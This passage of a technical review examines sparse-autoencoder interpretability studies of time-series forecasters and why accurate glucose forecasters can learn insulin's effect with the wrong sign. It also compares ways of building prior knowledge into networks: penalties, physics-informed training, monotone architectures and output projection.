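Chronos-T5-Large is a time-series foundation model with 710 million parameters. It sorts each value of a series into one of 4,096 bins and handles the bins much as a language model handles words. Mishra trained autoencoders at six points in the model, three in the encoder (which processes the past) and three in the decoder (which produces the forecast). Each autoencoder represented a hidden state of 1,024 numbers using a dictionary of 8,192 features, with 64 active at a time.

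To label the features, Mishra fed the model synthetic series with known properties, such as trends, seasonal cycles and sudden shifts in level, and looked for features whose activity correlated with a property. This method labelled 17.2% of the 49,152 features. The share ranged from 59.8% at the end of the encoder to 3.1% halfway through the decoder.

Mishra then used electricity-transformer data to test whether the model's forecasts depend on the features. In each test, Mishra set one feature to zero, decoded the rest, put the result back into the model and measured the rise in CRPS, an error score for probabilistic forecasts. Mishra ran 392 of these tests, all in the encoder, and the forecast got worse every time. Mishra concluded that each tested feature carries information that the model uses and can't recover from the other features. A second experiment removed features cumulatively.

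| Encoder layer | Features tested | Median rise in error, one removed | Largest rise, one removed | Error during cumulative removal, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64 | 0.95 | 26.32 | 7.05 → 21.54 |
| 11 | 64 | 1.26 | 38.61 | 2.61 → 25.32 |
| 23 (last) | 64 | 2.98 | 11.65 | 3.62 → 2.73 |
| 23, larger run | 200 | 2.37 | 2.44 | 3.59 → 3.58 |

The bottom row doesn't fit the conclusion. Removing any one of the 200 features raised the error by about 2.37, with a standard deviation of only 0.03, yet removing all 200 left the error unchanged. If each feature carried its own information, the increases should have added up.

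The test procedure offers a simpler explanation. Write dⱼ for the direction of feature j. After the removal of that feature, the model no longer receives its original state x. It receives

x̂ − zⱼ·dⱼ = x + (x̂ − x) − zⱼ·dⱼ

The term in brackets is the autoencoder's copying error, which is the same whichever feature the analyst removes. Suppose this error alone has an effect of about 2.37 and the 200 features have almost none. Removing any single feature would then show an effect of about 2.37, and the cumulative curve would stay flat because the autoencoder is in place from the start. Small effects are also to be expected when only 64 of 8,192 features are active at a time, since removing an inactive feature changes nothing.

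This is an inference, because Mishra doesn't report the run that would settle it, with the autoencoder in place and nothing removed. Subtracting zⱼ·dⱼ from the original x would also avoid the problem, since the copying error would never enter the model. Mishra suggests that the last encoder layer holds features for other kinds of data, which do slight harm on this dataset. That could explain the fall from 3.62 to 2.73 in the smaller run, but not why 200 different features should have nearly the same effect.

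The copying error can't explain all of these increases, though. It would add the same amount to the forecast error for every feature in a layer, but in layer 11 the largest increase is about 30 times the median. A few features there probably do matter a lot, although the numbers are rough. Removing one feature in that layer added 38.61 to the forecast error, while the total error after removing 64 features together was 25.32. Either the features interact strongly or four sampled forecasts per series are too few, and Mishra describes these smaller runs as statistically limited.

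Other work on foundation models also casts doubt on the idea that every feature is indispensable. *Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models* reports redundant components in the middle layers of several leading models. *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models* (Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues, 2025) found blocks of layers with similar representations, and engineers can use this similarity to decide what to prune. A redundant layer can still contain an important feature, but it is a strong claim that such models can't recover what that feature provides from the other features.

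### A small network with little to find

Yıldırım applied autoencoders to the one-layer PatchTST and got nearly the opposite result. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations in the middle of the feed-forward part, the small ordinary network that follows self-attention. This layer has between 32 and 256 activations, depending on the dataset. Yıldırım trained dictionaries with half as many features as activations, the same number, and four times as many. If the layer held many overlapping features, the largest dictionary should have separated them and preserved the forecasts better than the smallest.

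Increasing the dictionary size eightfold changed the forecast error by only 0.214% on average. Yıldırım also ran the control that is missing for Chronos, inserting the autoencoder without removing any features. This changed the error by between −1% and +3.3%. Amplifying the ten most active features fivefold shifted the forecasts by about 0.031 on average, compared with a typical forecast error of roughly 0.2 to 0.5.

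One piece of evidence is weaker than the paper's abstract implies. Yıldırım expected a network without superposition to leave much of a large dictionary unused, and the abstract describes large portions as inactive. Only one of the eight datasets, on road traffic, shows this, with 55% to 66% of features inactive at three of its four forecast horizons. On the other seven datasets, 7% or less are inactive. Yıldırım argues that the extra features help reconstruct the activations but don't affect the forecast, which the other two tests support.

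Yıldırım's eight benchmarks include four versions of the transformer dataset that Mishra used, so a difference in data can't be the whole explanation. The networks differ much more. The small PatchTST was trained on one dataset at a time, and on the transformer data its main vectors have just 16 numbers. Chronos was trained on many kinds of series before being applied to the transformer data, so it may carry features for retail sales or weather that are not needed to forecast transformer temperature.

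Both findings can therefore be right, each for its own network. Yıldırım shows that good forecasts on these benchmarks don't require superposition, because one network forecasts well without any sign of it. This is little evidence of what a large pretrained model does when it has to handle many kinds of data. Mishra shows that an autoencoder can find features in such a model and that a few of them matter, but this isn't evidence that the task requires them.

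Each study is also narrow. Mishra removed features in one model on one dataset. Yıldırım looked only at the feed-forward activations, which are twice as wide as the network's main vectors and so should be the least crowded part of the network. Yıldırım acknowledges that attention and the main vectors may hold more structure, and that training the autoencoder differently might find it. A glucose forecaster such as the benchmark's LSTM, like the small PatchTST, is trained for a single task. But it has to process insulin and meal data as well as glucose, and Yıldırım expects medical series to be among those that may need richer features.

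### Features from a network that has learned nothing

More papers are reporting readable features in foundation models. *Finding the Zeitgeist in Time Series Foundation Models* (Divo, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) reports sparse features that match coherent patterns in time. Yıldırım identifies the model in that study as Chronos-2, a successor to the Chronos model that Mishra examined. *TimeSAE* describes features in another model, MOMENT-1-large, that shift the output predictably when turned up. The paper's autoencoder reproduces 79% of the variance in the hidden states. The remaining 21% could contain information that the model uses but that inspecting the dictionary would not reveal.

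Yıldırım cites a 2025 finding by Heap, Lawson, Farnik and Aitchison that sparse autoencoders extract seemingly interpretable features even from transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. Yıldırım takes this to mean that some features may reflect statistical properties of the input data, and so judges features by their effect on forecasts.

The same thing could easily happen with time series. A network with random weights still turns a rising curve and a flat one into different hidden states, and an autoencoder can pick up the difference. The bird classifier that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used depends on this, because its linear layer identifies many of the birds from the outputs of random, untrained filters. A feature that correlates with sudden shifts in level may therefore show only that the input contained such shifts.

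A simple control is to train an autoencoder on a copy of the model with random weights, label its features in the same way, and compare the share that get labels. If 50% of the features at the end of an untrained Chronos encoder also got labels, the 59.8% in the trained one would be much less impressive. Mishra reports no such comparison. The removal tests partly address this concern, at least in the layers where the damage from removing a feature varies widely between features.

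### Concepts in intensive care

The method of Yeo and colleagues comes closest to what a doctor would want. Their autoencoder works on networks that predict death, readmission or a long stay from the first 48 hours of intensive-care records, which contain about 135 variables per patient. Each of its 1,280 dictionary entries consists of a small set of variables and up to four time windows. One entry might cover low blood pressure and the drugs used to treat it during one part of the night. A separately trained selector picks the entries that drive a particular prediction.

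Removing entries in order of importance made the predictions steadily worse, and hurt them more than removing entries in random order. When Yeo and colleagues retrained everything from scratch, matching entries shared 77% of their variables. On four of the five networks, the values identified from the entries changed the prediction more than those chosen by any attribution method in the comparison. The method did much worse than TSR on the fifth network, STraTS (0.016 against 0.071), which mixes its variables too early for the autoencoder to separate them.

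Other evidence comes from four clinicians who rated a sample of 30 concept labels, with average ratings between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5. But a language model wrote each label based on the patients in whom the corresponding entry was most active. A label can therefore describe those patients well without describing how the network uses the entry.

Part of the readability also comes from the design. Yeo and colleagues found that removing the time windows and the grouping of variables by organ system had little effect on how well the entries accounted for predictions, but it cut the share of an entry's variables that belonged together clinically from 91.9% to 36.9%. The networks evidently didn't organise their hidden states that way by themselves. The design is reasonable for a doctors' tool, provided nobody assumes the network learned the time windows.

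In the final test, a language model turned either the entries or the integrated gradients scores into a written explanation. The clinicians' majority votes favoured the entries for concept-based reasoning and practical usefulness, but the two were almost tied on faithfulness to the data and the prediction. When Yeo and colleagues removed the labels, the entries no longer clearly outperformed the scores. They also caution that a language model with strong medical knowledge can write a fluent explanation from any source, so a convincing paragraph about a patient is weak evidence of how the network reached its prediction.

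## Can an accurate forecaster have a known cause backwards?

Changing the insulin input and seeing which way the forecast moves is a more direct test of what a glucose forecaster has learned about insulin. With everything else equal, more insulin should lower the forecast. In several networks with competitive accuracy, it raises the forecast instead, mostly because of the data.

### One unit for every ten grams

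Take an invented patient whose glucose rises by 4 mg/dL for every gram of carbohydrate and falls by 30 mg/dL for every unit of insulin. The patient always takes one unit per 10 grams, so a meal of c grams comes with c/10 units, and glucose changes by

4·c − 30·(c/10) = c

A linear forecaster with weight a on carbohydrate and weight b on insulin predicts a·c + b·c/10. It fits every meal perfectly as long as a + b/10 = 1. The true weights satisfy this condition, but so do infinitely many others:

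| Carbohydrate weight a | Insulin weight b | Forecast change: 60 g with 6 units | Forecast change: 3 units, no food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (true) | −30 (true) | +60 | −90 |
| 1 | 0 | +60 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.099 | +60 | +0.3 |
| 0.5 | 5 | +60 | +15 |
| 0 | 10 | +60 | +30 |

The third row has the smallest weights that fit (the lowest a² + b²), and gradient descent from zero ends there. Designers usually rescale inputs so that they all vary by similar amounts. Carbohydrate and insulin then become identical inputs and get equal weights, which convert to the fourth row in the original units. A nonlinear network with random starting weights may end somewhere else, but nothing in these data favours −30.

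A single dose of insulin without a meal would show which value of b is right, because only b = −30 predicts the resulting fall of 90. So would a meal without insulin. Real data contain both. *Causal mediation pathways in continuous postprandial glucose monitoring for type 1 diabetes* (Hilligoss and Qu, 2026) reports that 4% to 22% of meals in the OhioT1DM dataset had no bolus, depending on the participant group and meal type. But such cases are a minority, and training by average error gives them little weight.

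Missing records can even make the wrong value of b fit better than the right one. If the patient's pump records 6 units but the patient forgets to log the 60-gram meal, the data contain insulin without food, followed by a glucose rise of 60, exactly as b = +10 predicts. This is a realistic problem, since one OhioT1DM participant logged only 31 of at least 141 expected meals.

Insulin data can therefore improve a forecast without the network learning what insulin does. Jeffries and colleagues found insulin a more helpful input than carbohydrate for most models, perhaps partly because pumps record doses more reliably than people log meals. Insulin data may then be useful partly as a record of meals, as in the last row of the table. They probably help in other ways too, because they also improved forecasts after correction boluses, which people take to lower high glucose.

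Hilligoss and Qu tried to separate the two effects in 190 real meals eaten by twelve adults. They estimated that an extra 30 grams of carbohydrate directly raised glucose two hours later by 14.8 mg/dL, and lowered it by 9.6 mg/dL through the extra insulin people took. The sum, 5.2 mg/dL, was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimates depend on adjusting for everything relevant before the meal, which nobody can fully check. Still, as with the invented patient, the two opposing effects mostly cancel, and Hilligoss and Qu point out that they can't be recovered from prediction accuracy alone.

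### Pumps that react to rising glucose

Automated pumps add a second confusion, because they deliver more insulin when glucose is high or rising. Suppose a pump gives 1 unit of insulin for every 60 mg/dL that it predicts glucose will rise, and each unit lowers glucose by 30 mg/dL. A predicted rise of 60 leads to 1 unit and an actual rise of 30, and a predicted rise of 120 leads to 2 units and an actual rise of 60. In the pump's log, each additional unit goes with an additional rise of 30 mg/dL, even though each unit lowered glucose by 30.

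If the forecaster's inputs include everything the pump reacted to, the dose adds no new information, and the data again leave the insulin weight undetermined. If the pump reacted to something missing from those inputs, the dose is useful evidence that glucose is about to rise, and minimising the error pushes the insulin weight towards the wrong sign.

In *From Prediction to Practice*, Namazi and Shakeri (2026) measured this effect in a simulator of type 1 diabetes, where they could rerun the same day with different insulin. They trained forecasters on virtual adults whose insulin doses were set by a simulated version of Control-IQ, a commercial pump algorithm. They then paired runs that had the same history and the same meals but different insulin delivery from some point on, and compared the predicted and simulated effects of the insulin change four hours later.

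When basal delivery changed, six of the seven trained models predicted the wrong direction in more than 90% of cases. One of the six was ARIMAX, a classical linear model, so the problem isn't confined to deep networks. The seventh model, DLinear, forecasts glucose from past glucose alone, so it predicts no effect. Its typical error in the size of the effect was 52 mg/dL, compared with 87 to 141 for the six models that used insulin data.

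The models did better with boluses. Excluding DLinear, they got the direction right in 48% to 86% of cases. Namazi and Shakeri suggest this is because the misleading association was smaller relative to the true effect. In ordinary operation, each extra unit of basal insulin was associated with glucose 65.5 mg/dL higher, while the true effect in the altered runs was a fall of 11.5. For boluses, the figures were a rise of 7.5 and a fall of 3.3. Namazi and Shakeri caution that these associations don't establish a unique cause.

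Doctors create the same pattern when they prescribe insulin for high glucose. *FlatASCEND* (2026) describes a model that generates sequences of clinical events, and it too associates insulin with higher glucose afterwards. The paper attributes this association to this prescribing practice.

### Two networks, one with the right sign

Prendin, Pavan and colleagues (2023) gave an earlier demonstration with real data in *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction*. They trained two 64-unit LSTMs on six weeks of data from one OhioT1DM participant and tested them on the last ten days. The only difference was that one network had a fixed filter at its input. The filter replaced each insulin entry with a curve of the insulin still active over the next six hours, and each meal with a curve of the carbohydrate not yet absorbed. The two curves have different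 shapes, which makes the effects of insulin and food easier to tell apart.

The two networks were almost equally accurate. The RMSE for forecasts 30 minutes ahead was 21.43 mg/dL for the plain network and 21.67 for the filtered one, and at 60 minutes it was 33.16 and 33.45. But according to SHAP scores, insulin raised the plain network's forecasts and mostly lowered the filtered network's. Prendin and colleagues also used each network to choose insulin doses to see how this difference mattered in practice.

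Their dosing rule ran from two hours after a meal, whenever glucose was above 180 mg/dL. It tried a range of doses i and picked the one with the lowest value of

J = (ĝ − 120)² + 10·i²

where ĝ is the forecast glucose if the person takes that dose. The first term penalises a forecast far from 120 mg/dL, and the second penalises large doses. If a network treats insulin as raising glucose, any dose makes both terms worse when the forecast is already above 120, so the best choice is always zero.

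The rule never recommended a correction when it used the plain network. With the filtered network's 30-minute forecasts, it recommended a median of one bolus and 4.3 units per meal. In a simulation fitted to the participant's own data, these corrections raised the median share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL from 60.9% to 80.7%, with no time below 70.

A reversed sign can cause a dangerous dose as well as withhold treatment. Suppose a forecaster predicts 80 mg/dL without a dose and treats each unit as raising glucose by 10. The formula above then gives 3.6 units, which would lower the invented patient's glucose by about 109. The rule runs only when glucose is above 180, which makes such a case unlikely but doesn't correct the forecaster's error.

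The study is small, with one participant and five post-meal periods. Prendin and colleagues chose a person who logged meals unusually well, and they kept only periods with no further food or correction doses for eight hours. The participant spent about 46% of the test period with glucose above 180 mg/dL, so almost any sensible extra insulin would probably have helped. The study shows that two equally accurate networks can give very different advice, but not how often this happens.

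### Twenty-five people and six models

Zhang, Que and Wang (2026) ran a broader test in *PMB-NN* on 25 people who used automated pumps. Their median age was 65, and each contributed six to eight weeks of data. Part of each person's data included reliable records of basal insulin, and for 24 of them an earlier part had no reliable records. Zhang and colleagues split each part by time, using the first 70% for training, the next 10% for choosing the best version of each model and the last 20% for testing.

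Every network received three hours of glucose, insulin and carbohydrate data, along with the time of day and estimates of the insulin and carbohydrate still active. It forecast glucose 30, 60 and 120 minutes ahead. The networks were an LSTM, a GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM), a transformer, a temporal convolutional network, and a second copy of the convolutional network that a physiological equation guided during training. The equation also made forecasts alone:

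dG/dt = −k·(G − G_b) − S·IOB + m·COB

This equation is a simpler relative of the minimal model, with a personal resting level G_b, a return rate k, and strengths S and m for active insulin (IOB, for "insulin on board") and active carbohydrate (COB). Zhang and colleagues fitted all four constants to each person but didn't allow S or m to be negative, so neither effect can have the wrong sign in the equation.

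For the guided network, they added a second term to the usual training loss:

L = L_f + L_c

L_f is the usual mean squared error, and L_c is the same error computed against the equation's forecast instead of measured glucose. Only the network produces the final forecast.

To test the response to insulin, Zhang and colleagues added a correction bolus to the network's input at moments in the test data when glucose was at least 180 mg/dL. They counted how often the forecast fell or stayed the same. The last column below gives the median share for the largest dose, 2 units, and the other columns give the median size of the error 30 minutes ahead.

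| Model | Error with basal records (mg/dL) | Error without basal records (mg/dL) | Forecast fell or stayed the same after added bolus |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 17.52 | 18.90 | 1% |
| GRU | 15.81 | 17.32 | 11% |
| Transformer | 16.03 | 18.65 | 41% |
| Convolutional network | 16.23 | 16.65 | 71% |
| Guided convolutional network | 16.24 | 15.38 | 85% |
| Equation alone | 18.89 | 16.60 | 100% |

The GRU had the lowest error when basal records were available, but its forecast usually rose after extra insulin, and the LSTM's almost always did. The scoring is also lenient because an unchanged forecast counts as correct, so a model that ignored insulin completely would score 100%.

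The equation alone had significantly larger errors than the guided network in all six combinations of forecast horizon and basal records. But without basal records, it beat all four ordinary networks at 30 minutes, despite having only four fitted constants. The guided network was significantly more accurate than every other model at 30 and 60 minutes without basal records, but with them its errors did not differ significantly from those of the ordinary networks.

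All the models passed the corresponding test for food, in which Zhang and colleagues added carbohydrate when glucose was at or below 80 mg/dL. The forecast rose or stayed the same in nearly every case. This fits the explanation above, because people often treat a low by eating without taking insulin, so the data include the effect of food alone. Glucose also tends to rise after meals taken with insulin, so a model can learn the right sign for carbohydrate from either kind of record.

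### How far the equation's guidance reached

A score of 85% is much better than 1%, but the guided network had learned little about insulin. Two extra units lowered its one-hour-ahead forecast by a median of only 3.9 mg/dL. When Zhang and colleagues raised the input for insulin on board without adding a bolus, the forecast fell or stayed the same in 57% of cases, not far above chance. The median fall was 0.36 mg/dL.

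They suggest that this input may have been redundant for the network, because recent glucose already reflects earlier insulin. Another reason is that the extra training term, L_c, compares the network with the equation only on recorded histories, never on altered ones. For the invented patient, an equation with the true weights forecasts a rise of 60 after a 60-gram meal, and so does a network with weights 0 and +10. L_c would be zero even though the network has insulin's effect backwards. Meals and insulin are less perfectly tied in real records, so L_c can help, but it provides no evidence about histories missing from the data.

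The equation also gave the network only weak guidance. With the median fitted constants for periods with basal records, 2 extra units of insulin on board lower the equation's forecast for an hour ahead by only about 6 mg/dL. The constants did not come directly from measured glucose. Training adjusted them to reduce L_c, which moved the equation and the network towards each other.

The two parts of the loss also conflicted. The gradient of each part is the direction of change in the network's weights that increases that part fastest. The cosine of the angle between two gradients is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Zhang and colleagues found median cosines of −0.90 with basal records and −0.83 without them, so a change that improved the fit to the data usually worsened agreement with the equation.

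This is evidence of conflict, but the conflict may be smaller than the numbers suggest. When training settles at the lowest value of L_f + L_c, the two gradients must cancel, so their cosine is exactly −1 unless both are zero. This happens even when the two goals differ only slightly. The cosine therefore shows that no nearby set of weights satisfied both goals, but not how far apart the goals were. Part of the conflict may come from factors the equation omits, such as exercise, and part from the misleading association between insulin and rising glucose.

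In a variant, Zhang and colleagues also fitted the equation directly to measured glucose and halved the weight on agreement. The variant had lower errors during high glucose when basal records were available, but without those records the network responded correctly to added boluses less often at 30 and 60 minutes.

All 25 participants used the same combination of pump and sensor, and Zhang and colleagues trained the networks from a single random seed. Because the data determine the insulin weight so poorly, another seed could change the ranking of the architectures. The more secure finding is that low error and the right response to insulin often did not occur in the same network.

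### Does a forecaster need to know causes?

A network that treats a bolus as a sign of a meal is using real information, and a forecaster's job is to predict. Whether this defence works depends on which of two quantities the user needs:

E[ΔG | u]  and  E[ΔG | do(u)]

The first is the average change in glucose on occasions when the person took u units, and it is what a model trained on recorded data estimates. The second is the average change if somebody sets the dose to u, whatever the person would otherwise have taken. For the invented patient, each extra unit raises the first by 10 mg/dL, because it comes with another 10 grams of food, but lowers the second by 30 mg/dL.

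That is enough for a passive alarm, which only has to warn of what will happen if people keep behaving as they did in the training data. But if the patient switches to one unit per 7.5 grams, a 60-gram meal comes with 8 units and glucose does not change, but the forecaster with weights 0 and +10 predicts a rise of 80. A new pump algorithm or a doctor's advice could have the same effect, so even an alarm needs checking after a change in treatment.

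Alarms also perform worse soon after a bolus, though the reversed sign may not be the reason. Namazi and Shakeri tested alarms on four groups of real patients, setting them to give about two false alarms a day. On average, the trained models gave at least 15 minutes' warning of 49.5% of lows that began within half an hour of a bolus, and 67.6% of other lows. But repeating the last reading, which uses no insulin data, produced a similar gap. In one group of children, this method caught 27.3% of lows after a bolus and 45.2% of the rest. Lows after a bolus therefore seem harder to predict, whatever a model has learned about insulin.

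The defence fails once a person or a pump uses the forecasts to choose doses, because comparing doses requires the second quantity. Low forecast error is then a poor guide to glucose control. In a preprint, Jenna Wiens and her colleagues compared an LSTM with the rule-based forecaster from Loop, an automated insulin system. They found that a model trained to minimise RMSE doesn't necessarily keep glucose in range for longer when a standard controller uses its forecasts.

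Getting the direction right isn't enough to choose a good dose either. In Namazi and Shakeri's simulations, ARIMAX predicted the direction of a bolus's effect best, at 86%, but chose the best available dose in only 6% of episodes. The best trained model did so in 31%, compared with 47.5% for always making the same choice, selected with hindsight. Scoring stopped after four hours, so it may have favoured large doses that cause low blood glucose later. Limiting both the models and the comparison to smaller doses didn't remove the problem.

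*SSM-CGM* (2025), a paper on another glucose forecaster, lists the standard assumptions for reading a forecast as the effect of an action. One is that nothing outside the recorded history influences both the action and later glucose. An unlogged meal violates this. Another is positivity, which requires that each action being compared had some chance of occurring after any given history. A pump that always gives the same dose after the same history violates positivity, and recording it for longer doesn't help. Deliberately varying the doses would help, and Namazi and Shakeri have published their simulated runs with deliberately altered insulin plans.

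## How can prior knowledge be put into a network, and how firmly does each way hold?

If nobody can vary the doses, the fact that insulin lowers glucose has to come from outside the data. Von Rueden and colleagues sort the ways of adding prior knowledge by where it enters: the training data, the architecture, the training loss or the final output. The rule "more insulin never raises the forecast" can enter at any of the four.

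| Entry point | How the insulin rule enters | Does the finished forecaster always obey it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Extra examples in which insulin lowers glucose | No |
| Training loss | A penalty when more insulin raises the forecast | No |
| Architecture | Weights that only let insulin lower the forecast | Yes, for every input |
| Final output | A correction to forecasts that break the rule | Yes, for the doses compared |

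A soft constraint penalizes violations of a rule in the training loss, but the finished network may still break the rule. A hard constraint is built into the architecture or the output step, so it holds for every input.

### Made-up examples

Any weights that satisfy a + b/10 = 1 fit the invented patient's meals, where a is the weight on carbohydrate and b the weight on insulin. Data from one insulin dose without food would determine both weights, and a simulator can supply it. But if the simulator wrongly predicts that 3 units lower glucose by 60 mg/dL instead of 90, the forecaster learns b = −20 and a = 3 instead of the true −30 and 4. The insulin weight has the right sign and the forecaster still fits every recorded meal, but it underestimates the effect of insulin by a third.

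This forecaster has only two weights, so a single example determines its response to every input. A network can fit the same example and still respond wrongly to 3 units at another glucose level, or an hour after a meal. It needs examples covering all the histories it will be used on, and training by average error may still fit some of them badly. Training on simulated data therefore doesn't guarantee correct responses, even in the simulated cases.

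The insulin rule is also too vague to produce training examples, because each example needs a specific glucose value and the rule gives only the direction of change. If a designer copies a real record, adds a unit of insulin and keeps the old glucose value as the target, the network learns that insulin has no effect, which technically satisfies the rule.

A simulator's forecast can also be given to the network as an additional input, as Von Rueden and colleagues describe. The network then has to learn only where the simulator is wrong. But it can learn to cancel the simulator's insulin effect if that lowers the error on recorded data.

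### A penalty for breaking the rule

A soft constraint changes what training minimises:

J = D + λ·V

D is the usual mean squared forecast error, V measures how badly the network breaks the rule, and the weight λ sets how much V counts. For the insulin rule, V could be

V = (1/K) · Σ max(0, ŷ(hₖ, uₖ + 1) − ŷ(hₖ, uₖ))²

For each of K histories hₖ, this term compares the forecast at the recorded dose uₖ with the forecast for one more unit, and counts only increases in the forecast. Von Rueden and colleagues point out that such a term doesn't need the true outcome. A designer can therefore calculate it for histories that never occurred, though Zhang and colleagues did not do this for their guided glucose network.

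When the data oppose the rule, the result is a compromise. Suppose unlogged meals make b = +10 the best fit, and the forecast error grows as (b − 10)². With a penalty of λ·b² on positive values of b, training minimises

(b − 10)² + λ·b²

which is lowest at b = 10/(1 + λ). If the penalty is λ·b, without the square, the lowest point is b = 10 − λ/2 until b reaches zero.

| Weight λ | Insulin weight b, squared penalty | Insulin weight b, unsquared penalty |
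|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 9.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 99 | 0.1 | 0 |

The squared penalty never quite removes the violation, because it becomes very weak near zero. The unsquared penalty removes it at a weight of 20. Neither makes b negative, let alone the true −30, because the penalty disappears once b reaches 0 and insulin has no effect. If the data don't oppose the rule, training can satisfy the penalty without fitting the data any worse. In the fully logged meals, for example, b = 0 fits as well as b = +10.

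The right λ depends on how strongly the data conflict with the rule, which the designer rarely knows in advance. Bielski, Eismont and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge-Guided Learning of Temporal Dynamics and its Application to Gas Turbines*, tried eight values. They trained an LSTM to predict a small turbine's power, which either stays constant or rises or falls by about 6.4 watts per second. Their penalty grew with the distance between the predicted rate of change and the nearest of these three rates. Very small values of λ made almost no difference. The forecast error was lowest at λ = 1,000 and rose sharply at 10,000, where the network no longer learned the correct steady levels of power.

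They could choose the weight by forecast error because the recorded data showed the turbine's true behaviour. For insulin, this method can fail completely, because with records that favour b = +10, the forecast error is lowest when λ is zero. The opposed gradients that Zhang and colleagues measured are a sign of a similar conflict.

A penalty also constrains a network only at the inputs where we calculate it. Suppose a version of V checks the slope of the forecast at doses of 0, 2, 4 and 6 units. A network whose slope at dose u is −10·cos(πu) passes, because its slope is −10 at each of these doses, but its slope is +10 at the unchecked doses of 1, 3 and 5 units.

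### When the rule is an equation

Physics-informed neural networks (PINNs), which Raissi and colleagues popularised in 2019, use an equation as the penalty. In a simple version for glucose, the network takes a time t and outputs the glucose level G(t). The calculus used in training also gives the exact slope of this curve, dG/dt. Moving every term of the minimal model to one side gives the residual:

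r(t) = dG/dt + p·(G − G₀) + X·G − M

If the residual is zero at all times, the curve obeys the equation. Training minimises the average of r² at chosen times, called collocation points, along with the errors at the starting value and any measurements. *Learning PDE Solvers with Physics and Data* (2026), a review of such methods, lists a low average loss with local violations of the equation as a typical failure. For example, a glucose curve could have a small average residual over a day even if it broke the equation for half an hour after every bolus.

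Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, documented much larger failures on simple problems. They distinguish the problem a designer would like to solve from the one a PINN solves:

minimise L subject to F = 0  versus  minimise L + λ·F

Here L measures the misfit to the known starting and boundary values, and F measures the departure from the equation. One test used the convection equation, which moves a wave along at speed β without changing its shape. The exact solution is easy to write down, but once β exceeded 10, the network's relative error was almost 100%, even after extensive tuning.

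Krishnapriyan and colleagues showed that the network was large enough to represent the right solution. They concluded that training failed because the penalty made the loss surface (the loss as a function of the network's weights) much more complicated. A smaller λ made the surface smoother but led to solutions that violated the equation. They proposed either starting with a slow wave and gradually raising its speed, or learning one short stretch of time after another. In their tests, these remedies reduced the error by a factor of 10 to 100.

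*PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting* (Andersen and Matsubara, 2026) gives a different diagnosis for the same equation. With β = 50, the network reached a low training loss but output zero almost everywhere. Zero satisfies the convection equation, since a flat surface has no slopes, but it doesn't match the starting wave. The network must therefore violate the equation somewhere between the wave and the flat region. The residual there dipped at the collocation points and was large between them. The loss at other, randomly chosen points stayed high throughout.

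Their remedy is to penalise the slope of the residual as well, which makes it harder for the residual to be small at one point and large right beside it. This removed the failure without changing the architecture. They also tested an earlier proposal, calculating with more decimal places. On a wave equation, this worked with a grid of 10,201 points but failed with 144. With the slope penalty added, 144 points were enough.

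The older diagnosis does fit the Allen–Cahn equation, which has sharp transitions. Andersen and Matsubara saw the training and test losses stall together on that equation, and higher precision solved the problem. For the convection equation, their explanation is more convincing because they looked between the points where the penalty applied.

Designers of forecasters can copy this check by calculating the violation on inputs left out of training, but they can't use a dense grid to do it. The convection problem has two inputs, position and time, whereas the benchmark's glucose LSTM takes in 180 time steps. Trying just ten glucose values at each step would mean testing 10¹⁸⁰ combinations. Most would be impossible glucose curves, but even the realistic ones are far too many to test.

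### Weights that can't break the rule

A monotone network is one whose output can move in only one direction as a chosen input increases. To build one for insulin, write the forecast as

ŷ = c + Σⱼ vⱼ · σ(gⱼ(x) − wⱼ·u),  with vⱼ ≥ 0 and wⱼ ≥ 0

where u is the dose, x stands for all the other inputs, each gⱼ can be any function, and σ is an activation that never decreases, such as ReLU. The slope with respect to the dose is

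dŷ/du = −Σⱼ vⱼ · σ′ · wⱼ

None of the factors in the sum can be negative, so the slope can never be positive. A designer can keep the weights non-negative by storing each one as e^θ and training θ. The rule then holds before, during and after training, for any history.

It can hold in an unhelpful way, though. Take the forecaster

ŷ = 100 + 10·ReLU(5 − u) + 5·ReLU(2 − u)

The network forecasts 160 mg/dL without insulin, 130 with 2 units, and 100 with either 5 or 10 units, because both ReLU terms have reached zero. It never breaks the rule, but its forecast couldn't be used to warn someone who doubled a 5-unit dose.

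The restriction also rules out some common designs. In a deeper network, the weights in every later layer that carries the insulin signal must also be non-negative. An LSTM multiplies its state by gates, so a gate that opens with more insulin raises a positive state but lowers a negative one. Self-attention has a similar problem because its mixing weights add up to one, so raising one lowers the others. Designers have to restrict the gates and attention further or keep insulin out of them.

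They must also find every input that depends on insulin doses. Suppose a forecaster has a weight of −1 on the latest bolus and +10 on insulin on board. It satisfies the rule when only the bolus column changes, but a real extra unit of insulin adds to both columns and raises the forecast by 9.

A conservation law, such as the fact that the body can't absorb more carbohydrate than a person ate, can be part of the architecture too. Let Qₜ be the carbohydrate still in the gut, mₜ the amount just eaten, and rₜ a fraction between 0 and 1 that the network outputs. Then

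absorbedₜ = rₜ·Qₜ  and  Qₜ₊₁ = Qₜ − rₜ·Qₜ + mₜ

After a 60-gram meal, fractions of 0.1 and 0.5 give 6 grams absorbed in the first step and 27 in the second, with 27 left. The absorbed and remaining amounts always add up to 60, whatever fractions the network outputs. This law holds in the body, but the design applies it only to logged meals. If the patient didn't log the meal, Q is zero and the network can't attribute the rise in glucose to food.

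Training can override some knowledge built into the architecture. Von Rueden and colleagues describe the knowledge-based networks of the 1990s, whose designers translated logic rules into units and weights, perturbed all the weights and then trained the network as usual. The rules provided a good starting point, but training could change the weights so that the network no longer followed them.

### Correcting the forecast

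The last opportunity to use prior knowledge comes after the network has produced its forecasts. *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (Beckh, Müller and colleagues, 2021) summarises its uses at this stage as comparing, benchmarking and post-processing. One form of post-processing is projection, which replaces the output with the nearest one that obeys a given rule.

Suppose the network forecasts 150, 156 and 144 mg/dL for doses of 0, 1 and 2 units. The second value breaks the rule. Projection looks for three new values that minimise

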